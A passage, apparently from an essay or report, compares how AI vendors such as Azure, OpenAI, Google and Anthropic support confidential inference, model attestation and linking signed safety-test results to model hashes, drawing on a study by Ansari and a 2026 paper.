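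The study's account of the market is slightly out of date and incomplete. Google's pilot took place after May, and OpenAI planned to make its evaluation platform read-only at the end of October 2026 and close it a month later. Ansari also left out Microsoft's Azure because Azure's OpenAI service largely duplicates OpenAI's own.

But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure has a service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. According to the same paper, Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. Ansari found no documentation of it among Anthropic's products, but the two accounts can both be right, because Anthropic may have published a design without selling a product based on it. Customers of the Azure service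 could verify that an approved model had produced the answers they received. To know how that model did on a safety test, they would also need a signed test result for a model with the same hash, which none of the four companies in Ansari's study offered.
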